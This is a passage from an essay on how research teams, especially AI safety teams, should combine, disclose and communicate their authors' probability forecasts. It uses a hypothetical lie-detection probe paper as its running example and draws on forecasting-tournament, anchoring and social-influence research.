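Unlike the other rules, the mean is guaranteed to have a Brier score equal to the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the credences, whatever the outcome.

Let y be 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Each author's error splits into two parts:

pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the authors gives

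average of (pᵢ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + (p̄ − y)² + 2(p̄ − y) × average of (pᵢ − p̄).

The last term is zero, because deviations from a mean always average to zero. Rearranging,

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

On the right are the average individual score and the variance. If the probe reaches 80%, the probe team gets

0.404 = 0.444 − 0.040,

and if it doesn't,

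0.132 = 0.172 − 0.040.

The identity holds for any numbers, so it does not prove that the team knows more than its members. Suppose five people know nothing and write down random numbers between 0 and 1. In the long run, their individual Brier scores average about 0.333, and the score of their mean averages about 0.267. Pooling improves their score by 0.067, more than it improves the probe team's. But someone who ignored all five and wrote 0.50 would score 0.25, which is better than the pooled score.

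The variance measures how much the authors disagree, and it doesn't depend on the outcome. If five authors all answered between 0.34 and 0.39, with the same mean as the probe team, they would get the same pooled score. Pooling would improve on their average score by only 0.0003, because their individual scores would already be close to the pooled one.

The mean is also not guaranteed to score as well as the best author. The authors at 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 all score better than the mean if the probe succeeds, and those at 0.02 and 0.30 do if it fails. A reader who knew whom to trust should ignore the mean, but it is useful because readers usually don't know.

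The geometric mean of odds can do worse than the authors' average score. If the probe succeeds, the geometric mean scores 0.52, while the authors average 0.44 (lower is better). Only testing can establish whether the geometric mean does better over many questions.

### What the tournaments found

Much of the evidence comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for European Union membership. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used over 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 such events. Its formula averages the log-odds of the forecasts and then extremizes the result, moving the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. It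 beat several widely used rules for combining forecasts.

The table gives the average Brier scores from two later comparisons, which show how large the differences are. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) pooled early forecasts of 123 events by the project's superforecasters, with 17 to 34 people on each event. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Jaime Sevilla, 2021) pooled forecasts on 899 Metaculus questions.

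| Forecast | Superforecasters | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| The same base rate for every question | 0.152 | 0.230 |
| Mean | 0.132 | 0.138 |
| Median | not tested | 0.134 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.128 | 0.130 |
| Extremized | 0.123 | 0.126 |

The pooling rules rank in the same order in both columns, with the extremized forecast first and the mean last. But the differences between rules are small compared with the benefit of having forecasts at all. On Metaculus, the plain mean improved on the base rate by 0.092, and switching from the mean to the best rule in the table added another 0.012. Sevilla got a slightly larger improvement by keeping the mean and giving recent forecasts more weight, which lowered the mean's score from 0.138 to 0.122.

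Some of extremizing's advantage may also come from overfitting, because Sevilla chose the factor of 1.5 that worked best on questions whose answers he already had. He also tried a method from a theoretical paper by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden. Its factor approaches about 1.73 for large groups and doesn't depend on the data. This method also scored 0.126, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. The theory assumes that each additional forecaster adds less new information than the one before. Neyman commented on Sevilla's post that the theory offers guidance, but he thought the factor should ultimately come from evidence.

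*Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) reports the test closest to the situation of a small research team. It compares many pooling rules on three sets of forecasts, mostly from groups of about ten. In one set, participants used the IDEA protocol to judge whether 25 findings from the social and behavioural sciences had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. Most of the rules did slightly better than the mean and the median, but most performed similarly to one another.

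Hanea and colleagues included an extremizing rule and tuned it to those 25 findings, which they note can't be done when the outcomes are unknown. The tuned rule would change the probe team's mean from 0.36 to 0.15. It may have suited psychologists judging other people's studies, but nobody has tuned one for AI safety researchers judging their own methods.

### How averaging helps

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, used Good Judgment Project data to study why combining forecasts improves accuracy. They divided forecasters' errors into bias, which shifts everyone's forecasts in the same direction; noise, which varies randomly between people; and missing information. Averaging helped almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained volunteers forecasting 30 days ahead, the reduction in noise improved the Brier score by about 0.07.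 Averaging also added some bias and lost some information, which worsened the score by about 0.02 and left a net improvement of about 0.05.

Large crowds did only a little better than crowds of five, which sounds encouraging for a team of five authors. But those crowds were random samples of volunteers working alone, and coauthors' errors are likely to be much more similar. Suppose each author's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two authors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

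σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n).

Averaging five authors' probabilities reduces the error variance to 20% of a single author's if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but only to 60% if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, averaging even a thousand authors' probabilities would still leave about 50%. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the authors share, such as the optimism of people who chose to work on probes.

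### Extremizing and shared evidence

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why a pooled forecast is often too close to 0.5. One reason is that probabilities stop at 0 and 1. Someone who should say 0.02 can err upwards by a lot but downwards by at most 0.02, so random errors tend to pull the mean towards the middle. The median avoids this problem, and averaging log-odds arguably does too.

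The other reason affects all three rules. Each forecaster knows that she has seen only some of the evidence, so she gives a cautious answer. If many people with different evidence all lean the same way, someone who could see all of it would be much more confident than any of them. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue more formally that a weighted average doesn't behave like a forecast based on all the forecasters' information.

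Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar illustrate this with two coins. A basket contains a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Somebody draws one at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so each forecaster gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 2/3, that it is the two-headed one. The right combined probability is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips, because the second flip doubles the odds to 4 to 1.

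Both the mean and the geometric mean of odds give 2/3, whether the forecasters saw the same flip or different flips. Extremizing with d = 2 gives 4/5, which is right if they saw different flips but overconfident if they saw the same one. The two reported probabilities are identical in both cases, so the right factor can't be chosen without knowing what the forecasters saw.

Coauthors have mostly seen the same flip. All five probe authors read the same results table, and if all five had said 0.30, that would be one reading of one experiment, agreed on by five people. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar also give a formula that shows how quickly the right factor shrinks as forecasters share more. If each of n forecasters uses a small part of all the relevant information, and any two of them share a fraction λ of what they use, the factor is approximately

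n / (1 + (n − 1)λ).

The formula strictly applies to a scale slightly different from log-odds. For five people who share no information, the factor is 5. If they share half their information it is 1.67, and if they share 90% it is 1.09. A team of five that extremizes by a factor of 1.5 is therefore assuming that any two authors share only about 58% of their information, which seems far too low for people who ran the same experiment. A factor of 1.09 would move the probe team's pooled figure only from 0.28 to 0.26.

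Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found something similar in practice. When forecasters had worked in a team and exchanged information, their remaining disagreements were mostly noise. Simple averages reduced this noise better than a more sophisticated method designed to merge separate pieces of information, because that method treated some of the noise as information. For superforecasters, who also worked in teams, the differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

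This is a good reason for coauthors not to extremize, but not every disagreement between them is noise. Two people can have the same data and use different parts of it. The author who gave 0.02 noticed that the planted lies all came with an instruction to lie. Her colleagues may have overlooked this, or considered it and dismissed it. If they overlooked it, she should tell them and the team should ask everyone for their probabilities again. That will improve the combined probability more than any change of formula, though discussion also makes the answers less independent. If they dismissed it, the team disagrees about what the evidence means, and averaging won't resolve that.

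### Choosing what to extremize away from

Moving a forecast away from 50% makes sense only if people would have said 50% before seeing any evidence. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where about one day in ten is wet. A forecast of 40% there is more extreme than one of 30%, even though it is closer to 50%, because it is further from the 10% base rate that everybody already knew. Each expert's forecast includes that base rate, so averaging two experts' forecasts counts it twice. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the pooled forecast away from the base rate.

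This choice matters more for the probe team than the choice between the mean and the median. To extremize away from a base rate, the team subtracts the log-odds of the base rate from its average log-odds, multiplies the difference by d, and adds the result to the log-odds of the base rate. With d = 1.5, the same five credences give these results.

| Assumed base rate of success for similar methods | Extremized probability |
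|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 |
| 30% | 0.27 |
| 10% | 0.42 |

If only a tenth of similar methods succeed, the authors' probabilities are above the base rate, and extremizing raises the pooled forecast further. On Metaculus, where 36% of questions resolved positively, Sevilla found that moving forecasts away from that rate lowered the score from 0.126 to 0.120. He could calculate the 36% only after the questions had resolved, though he found signs that it was fairly stable over time. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI safety methods.

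Lichtendahl and colleagues also show that shared information reduces how much a team should extremize. In some of their models, it makes the best combined forecast less extreme than the average.

### Twenty-two people divided over AI risk

The problems with pooling are worst when a group has split in two. After its 2022 tournament on extinction risk, the Forecasting Research Institute studied people who disagreed strongly about AI. For this study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

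For eight weeks in 2023, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover for at least a million years. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received since GPT-4 came out, rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

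Somebody who wanted one number from this study could take the mean of the two medians:

(20% + 0.12%) / 2 ≈ 10%.

The geometric mean of odds gives

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, or a probability of about 1.7%.

The arithmetic and geometric means of the same two probabilities differ by a factor of six. A government that would act on a risk above 5% should act if it uses the arithmetic mean, but not if it uses the geometric mean. Its policy would depend on the formula, and nobody said anything in eight weeks of discussion that helps to choose between the two.

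Both figures also give the two groups equal weight, because the researchers recruited equal numbers from each by design. If they had recruited 5 concerned participants and 17 sceptics, weighting the same medians by headcount would give a mean of about 4.6%, just below the government's threshold. The group's average therefore doesn't estimate what experts in general believe.

A pooled figure would also hide where the groups agreed. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas (medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low human wellbeing and the loss of half the population, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how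 soon things might go wrong and how badly, which readers couldn't learn from a pooled figure of 10% or 1.7%.

Even people in the same group could be similarly concerned for opposite reasons. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Six of the concerned participants thought such growth would make catastrophe less likely, and five thought it would make it more likely. One participant would raise their estimate of the risk from about 30% to 60% because the growth would show that AI had become extremely powerful. Another would lower theirs from about 10% to 1% because it would show that people had kept powerful AI under control. If the growth happened, their average forecast would rise from about 20% to about 30%, and a reader who saw only the average wouldn't know that one of them had become much less worried.

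The probe team has a smaller version of this split. Four authors average 0.45, and one gives 0.02 because she thinks the probe detects the instruction to lie. A developer could treat these as two hypotheses. If she is right, the chance of success is 0.02, and if she is wrong it is 0.45. Giving her hypothesis a probability of one in five leads to

0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.364,

which is exactly the team's mean. So using the mean amounts to giving her a one in five chance of being right because she is one author out of five. A developer who found her criticism convincing and gave it an even chance would get 0.235 instead.

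Treating the disagreement as two hypotheses also shows how much one experiment could change the forecast. A test on a model trained to hide something might move the forecast most of the way to 0.02 or to 0.45, but a developer who saw only 0.36 couldn't know that. The AI risk study had no such experiment. Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of the best near-term questions they found to close only about 5% of the gap when it resolves in 2030.

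### What to print beside a pooled number

A research team that wants a combined figure should use the mean or the median and not extremize it. The geometric mean of odds has a slightly better record in tournaments, but that advantage comes from questions with dozens of forecasters who had at least some separate information. The questions were also about elections and wars, not about whether researchers' own methods would work. A small team would gain little from this more complicated rule, and one extreme answer can change its result a lot.

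Authors should choose the rule before anyone answers. Otherwise a team could try all four and report the median's 0.40 if it was enthusiastic or 0.19 if it was cautious, and either way it would have followed a respectable method. Readers also need to know how many people answered, whether anyone declined, and what evidence the authors shared. If the team used unequal weights, as in Cooke's model, it should report them, and if it extremized, it should give the factor and the base rate.

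The individual answers are the most important thing to include. For the invented probe paper, the whole disclosure could be as short as this:

> The mean of our five probabilities of success is 0.36, with equal weights (the individual answers were 0.02, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60). We chose the mean before anyone answered. We had all seen the same results, and we answered before discussing them. The author who answered 0.02 thinks the probe detects the instruction to lie. Without her answer, the mean is 0.45.

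A reader who prefers another rule for combining the probabilities can easily apply it to these five numbers, but couldn't recover them from 0.36 alone. The calculation doesn't need names, so a team that wants to protect its most junior member can list the numbers without names, in order of size.

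## Whether anchoring and group pressure distort the numbers

According to the probe team's disclosure, the authors answered before discussing the question. In a real lab they would have been talking about the probe for months, and each would have a good idea of what the others thought, particularly what the project lead thought. This could distort their numbers, and the published numbers could then distort other people's forecasts about the same probe.

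### How strong anchoring is

Anchoring occurs when a number someone has already seen pulls their later estimate toward it. In the best-known demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who got the number 10 and 45% among people who got 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

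Anchoring was one of ten psychological effects that replicated consistently when *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested 13 of them on 36 groups of participants. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remained large after corrections for publication bias. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that about 80% of people who see a high number answer above the average of people who see a low one.

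The meta-analysis also found that random numbers, like the ones on the wheel, have weaker effects or none. A colleague's probability may be a stronger anchor, since anchors that were less informative about the answer had less influence in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants. Some of a colleague's influence is reasonable. If the colleague who ran every experiment says 0.60, moving towards 0.60 may be a way of learning from her. But the final answer doesn't show how much of the movement was learning and how much was anchoring.

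It is less clear whether expertise protects people. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that experienced researchers are prone to the same kinds of bias when they think intuitively. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* describes earlier findings on experts and anchoring as mixed. In its own two experiments, however, participants made experts at a perceptual task anchored less than novices. In the metastudy, people who felt they knew more about a question also anchored less.

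This may not help the probe authors much. They are experts on their probe, but nobody has much experience forecasting how well probes will work on models that don't exist yet. A lab also can't solve the problem by finding its least suggestible members. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and concluded that existing measures can't reliably show who is more susceptible.

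### What happens when a group sees its own answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered each question five times. Between answers, they saw the group's average, everyone's answers, or nothing. The students were paid for accuracy, so they had no reason to agree for the sake of it.

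When students saw other people's answers, their own answers moved much closer together, but the group's error hardly changed. With the group's twelve answers ranked in order, the true value was also about one place closer to the edge, which made their range a worse guide for an outsider. The students also became more confident.

But a group's squared error is its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates, so a narrower spread with the same group error means the individual students became more accurate on average. Becker (2018) makes this point in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* and cites a reanalysis of the Lorenz data that confirmed it.

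Suppose the five probe authors see one another's numbers and each moves halfway to the mean of 0.364.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Credences | 0.02, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.19, 0.33, 0.38, 0.43, 0.48 |
| Mean | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Average individual Brier score if the probe succeeds | 0.444 | 0.414 |
| Average individual Brier score if it fails | 0.172 | 0.142 |

The average individual score improves by 0.03 whatever the outcome, and the pooled forecast stays the same. But a reader of the second list would think that the team broadly agreed, and would have no reason to ask why one author had expected failure. The second list omits information about disagreement, which is the main reason to print individual numbers.

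Becker's thesis also includes an experiment with more encouraging results, which he, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people to estimate things such as the number of sweets in a jar. Some worked in networks of 40 in which everyone had the same number of connections. After each of their first two answers, they saw their connections' average answer and could revise their own. The spread of their answers fell by 43%, as one would expect from the Lorenz study, but this time the error of the group's mean also fell, by 10%, and the error of its median fell by 12%. Control groups who revised their answers without seeing anyone else's showed no significant improvement in either.

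The group improved because people who started close to the truth revised their answers less than people who started far from it, so the average moved towards the better-informed members. Becker argues that the Lorenz experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size.

In other networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else, and their first answer largely determined which way the group's estimates moved. The error of the mean fell by 43% when that answer moved the group towards the truth and rose by 19% when it moved the group away. Across all the centralised networks, the mean did not reliably improve.

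### When the senior author speaks first

A lab meeting in which the senior author speaks first resembles Becker's centralised network. Suppose each of the other four authors moves a third of the way from their probability towards hers. If the senior author is the one who believes 0.60, the five answers become 0.21, 0.40, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.44. If she is the one who believes 0.02, they become 0.02, 0.21, 0.27, 0.34 and 0.41, with a mean of 0.25. A developer who should install the probe if its chance of success is above 0.3 would install it in the first case but not in the second, even though the evidence and the five people's initial beliefs are the same.

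A dominant voice can sometimes help a group. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments (2,885 participants), including those of Lorenz and Becker. When a few people's guesses were wildly too high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because the extreme guesses counted for less. When the guesses were closer to a bell curve, equal influence worked better. A probability can't be above 1, so a team pooling probabilities has little need for this protection.

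Pressure to conform is probably stronger in a lab than in these experiments, because the most junior probe author sees the senior author every day. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately left out authority and group pressure, and the students' answers still converged. Becker describes a 1955 study by Deutsch and Gerard in which people conformed significantly less when they exchanged answers anonymously than when they could see one another.

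Careers, funding and release dates can also push all the answers in the same direction without anyone speaking first. Suppose the team's employer plans to release a model in March and cite the probe as one of its safeguards. Every author knows that a low number could delay the release. A team applying for a grant might instead prefer a number around 0.5, which suggests that the method is worth funding but needs more work.

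Nobody has measured how far such interests move AI safety researchers' forecasts, but there is evidence from financial analysts. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, cite earlier research showing that banks' business with companies and analysts' concern for their careers predictably bias Wall Street forecasts of company earnings. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports that personal rewards can also make people follow one another more. So interests may narrow the spread of forecasts as well as shift the average.

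### What a published forecast does to later ones

Da and Huang's study is the closest test of what happens when forecasters can see earlier forecasts. They worked with Estimize, a website where professional analysts, students and others forecast companies' earnings. Users could normally see the current average and one another's forecasts before making their own. For randomly chosen stocks, Da and Huang hid this information from randomly chosen users until they had made a forecast, then showed it to them and let them revise.

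In the pilot, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for 10 of 13 stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. If the two averages were equally good, the blind one would be more accurate for at least 10 of the 12 stocks without a tie only about one time in 50. But individually, the people who could see others' forecasts were more accurate. They made better use of public information but put less weight on what only they knew, so their average included less new information.

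When influential Estimize users forecast too high or too low, later users followed them, and the errors persisted in the final average. These influential users were no more accurate than anyone else. Estimize began hiding earlier forecasts from all users in November 2015 because of these results. According to the Mendoza School of Business, the site's average beat Wall Street's 64% of the time when users couldn't see other forecasts and 57% when they could.

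Something similar could happen if the probe team printed its mean of 0.36 and someone later surveyed 20 other researchers about the same probe. Suppose their own views would average 0.20, but each has read the paper and moves halfway to 0.36. The survey average would be 0.28, and asking 200 researchers instead of 20 wouldn't bring it closer to 0.20. The result would also look like independent support for the team's forecast, even though much of the agreement came from the paper.

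A later survey could also anchor people by including an earlier figure in its question. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each quantity, people gave a value that they thought had only a 10% chance of being too high, or only a 10% chance of being too low. A second group saw the first group's median answers and gave the odds that each was too high. If the method of asking made no difference, those odds should have been 9 to 1, for or against. They were 3 to 1, perhaps because people started from even odds, or from the number in the question, and didn't adjust far enough.

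Neither group was well calibrated. The first group had in effect given a 10% chance to events that happened 24% of the time. The second gave an average of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time. The probe team's question about an 80% detection rate is like those the second group answered, so it may draw answers towards 50%. Authors could first estimate the detection rate with a range, then give the probability that it will be at least 80%, and reconsider any inconsistent answers.

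Nobody appears to have tested how the credences authors report in a paper affect later forecasts. New safety methods are much less familiar than company earnings, and researchers might defer more to the people who built the method or distrust them. A conference could easily test this by giving the appendix with the authors' credences to a random half of its reviewers and asking all of them for a forecast.

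### What the remedies fix

Simply warning people about anchoring doesn't seem to work. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two replications of anchoring research that included such warnings. One failed, and the other had mixed results. The metastudy did find that debiasing reduced anchoring, but paying for accuracy made little or no difference. Scoring forecasts could still discourage authors from deliberately shading their numbers to please an employer.

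Authors could submit a first set of probabilities when they register the experiment, before they know the results and before months of lab meetings have brought their views together. They also couldn't adjust these numbers later to suit the result. If the author at 0.60 had been at 0.55 before the experiment, readers would learn that the 91% result barely affected her forecast. The appendix should print both sets, because the early one leaves out the paper's own evidence and so can't replace the later one. Early numbers also don't remove an author's stake in the method, which she may have had since she joined the project.

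**Private first estimates.** If authors write down their final probabilities before hearing anyone else's, the senior author can't anchor them. But they also need to know that nobody will connect the numbers with them, which isn't possible if the form goes to the senior author. In the Lorenz experiment, students' first answers seemed less spread out when they knew that others would see them. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students may have felt uneasy about being too far from everyone else.

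If the paper names the outside coordinator who collects the answers, readers know who is responsible for the record. The coordinator can confirm that the first answers came in before any discussion and that nobody changed them afterwards. Anyone who queries an unusually low answer should query unusually high ones in the same way. Anthropic didn't do this with its staff survey.

Authors could exchange written reasons before they see any probabilities. The author whose probability is 0.02 could then explain her criticism of the planted lies, and her colleagues could consider it before they could move towards her number or dismiss it. This should help spread information without anchoring anyone, but the evidence is thin. Almaatouq and colleagues note that open discussion sometimes works better than exchanging numbers and sometimes worse, and that talkative or persuasive people can dominate it.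 Writing the reasons down at least removes the advantage of being talkative.

After this exchange, one round of revision is probably enough. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six guessed proportions and saw one another's answers. The median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange, but only to 9.8 after the second. A narrow spread after discussion may only mean that people influenced one another, so readers also need to see the initial answers.

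Printing the range of authors' probabilities before the mean, as in "0.02 to 0.60, mean 0.36", takes no extra space and makes disagreement harder to miss, though it may not reduce anchoring. In the Lorenz experiment, the truth ended up nearer the edge of the group's answers when students saw only the average than when they saw every answer. But Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that both ways of sharing answers improved accuracy by similar amounts.

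Moving the numbers to an appendix will protect only readers who skip it. In the metastudy, a page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference. Outside forecasters should therefore give their own probabilities before they open the appendix, and could then revise them, as Estimize's users did in the experiment. A developer deciding whether to install the probe has no such reason to wait, because people who saw other forecasts were individually more accurate.

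### The cost of anonymity

Anonymity protects the junior author from her manager, but it also prevents readers from knowing whether the 0.02 came from the person who trained the probe or from an adviser who read one draft. Adding roles to the numbers would help, but in a team of five, "trained the probe" would identify the person. Readers also can't check whether whoever gave a number has been right before. Da and Huang list the chance to build a verifiable track record as one reason people contribute to Estimize. Anonymous authors couldn't build one, so they would have less reason to take care over their numbers.

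Anonymous forecasts hide each author's expertise, but this may matter less than it seems, since seniority and citations have been poor guides to forecasting skill. It is more serious that readers can't see an author's track record. A permanent pseudonym would let them follow one author's forecasts across papers, but it would identify her if it appeared on two papers that had no other author in common.

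Withholding the names only until the forecast resolves would avoid this problem, if each author agrees at the start. The junior author may have moved to another lab by the time the names are released, and if the probe has failed, her 0.02 will look much better than it would have at publication. If the probe has worked, she will have to defend a very bad forecast under her own name, so she has a reason to think carefully before giving that number.

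## How readers understand numbers, words and expert disagreement

Readers can misunderstand a probability even when the author chose it carefully. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a group of Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean favourable odds and authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed. The general who wrote the report later said he had expected "a fair chance" to be read as "not too good". Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) use this story to introduce *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, their study of what is lost when probabilities are expressed in vague words. This is only one case, and Kennedy might have gone ahead anyway, but experiments with thousands of readers have found similar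 misunderstandings.

### How far words drift towards the middle

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers from a university community to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and give the probability they thought the authors had meant in each. Some saw only the words, some could click a button to see the range the IPCC assigns to each word, and the rest saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence. The table compares the median answers of people who saw a range in the sentence with those of everyone else.

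| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median reading, word only in the sentence | Median reading, word and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no range, the typical reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. If the probe author who put success at 0.02 called it "very unlikely", such a reader would think she was slightly more hopeful than her colleague who put it at 0.30.

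Readers may have misunderstood the low terms partly because of how the sentences were worded. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, as in "very unlikely that hot extremes... will not continue to become more frequent". But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. Readers also interpreted the high terms as closer to 50% than intended, and a quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

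Putting the range in the sentence reduced the share of readings outside the IPCC's limits from 53% to 41% and made people's answers more alike. Readers shown narrower ranges than the IPCC's thought "likely" could cover values spanning 19 percentage points on average, compared with 32 for those shown the full range.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger version of this experiment, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people interpreted the terms as the IPCC did, rising to 40% when they saw the numbers. One of the researchers thought that people's opinions about climate change influenced their answers. Language also matters. *Lost in translation?*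 found that Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's meanings than British readers' were.

The IPCC could instead change its definitions to suit its readers. Budescu and three colleagues asked people what the four terms meant in everyday use, and used the American answers to set new boundaries. About 40% of British and Australian readings fell within the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Printing the numbers gives about as large an improvement. But a small research team can print a number today, whereas better definitions would need a survey and an organisation to maintain them.

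Readers can also disagree about what event a probability refers to. In the 2009 study, readers gave "likely" higher values in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues noted that other differences between the sentences might explain this, but advised authors to define events as precisely as possible. The probe team's resolution criterion would therefore help readers understand the forecast as well as score it later.

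### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues tested whether differences between probabilities such as 0.30 and 0.40 are meaningful, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made for the Good Judgment Project. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a wider category. With three categories, for instance, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They then calculated how much worse each forecast's Brier score became.

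The researchers chose categories that match how intelligence analysts write. Phrases such as "we judge" mean only that something is more likely than not, which gives two categories. Low, moderate and high confidence make three, and the official US list of probability terms has seven. The table gives the median increase in Brier score across the tournament's questions.

| Forecasters | Seven official terms | Three categories | Two categories |
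|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Every group lost accuracy, and the best forecasters lost the most. Their percentage losses look large partly because their scores were so close to zero. Someone who gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Rounding the 1% to 7% raises the score to about 0.005, which is fifty times as high but still excellent.

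The column for the official terms is the most useful for a research team, because the losses in it are tiny. Seven well-defined terms can preserve nearly all the information in a forecast if readers interpret them correctly. Friedman and colleagues assumed this when they replaced each term with the middle of its range, but the IPCC experiments suggest that real readers wouldn't interpret the terms that way. Misreading is a much bigger problem for words than coarseness is. Suppose the probe author's 0.02 is right and she calls success "very unlikely". A reader who takes the middle of the IPCC's range, 0.05, adds (0.05 − 0.02)² = 0.0009 to his expected Brier score. A reader who takes it to mean 0.33 adds 0.096, about a hundred times as much.

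### Why this may not hold for untested authors

Superforecasters had grounds for making fine distinctions because they had answered many questions and found out how they had done. Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many probability categories each person could use before adding more stopped detectably improving their score. The average superforecaster could use about 11. Their regression implies about three for an otherwise average person with no training and no team. This measure partly reflects how many questions people answered, because small losses in accuracy are easier to detect in a longer record.

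Working in a team and an hour of training each increased the number of useful categories. Education and numeracy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for accuracy. This is encouraging for AI safety researchers who have never forecast before, but it also suggests that a doctorate in machine learning doesn't replace practice.

The tournament's questions also closed sooner than the probe team's would, on average 76 days after the forecast, and the forecasters had no methods of their own to be optimistic about. Rounding can reduce error when forecasts are biased. Suppose methods that their authors give a probability of 0.60 succeed only 40% of the time. A reader who uses 0.60 adds 0.04 to their expected Brier score. If the authors had written "about as likely as not" and the reader had used the middle of the IPCC's range for that phrase, the reader would have added only 0.009.

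The tournament provides slight evidence of this. Across all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts (below about 14% or above about 86%) to the middle of their category slightly improved the median score but worsened the average. For superforecasters, it worsened both. The author who gave 0.02 may be more like a superforecaster or more like everyone else, and nobody can tell until she has a track record. *Precision of sets of forecasts*, a LessWrong post, objects that rounding makes scores jump about when there are few forecasts, and that it improves the scores of people who do worse than chance. A team that tried to measure its own precision this way from five or ten forecasts would learn very little.

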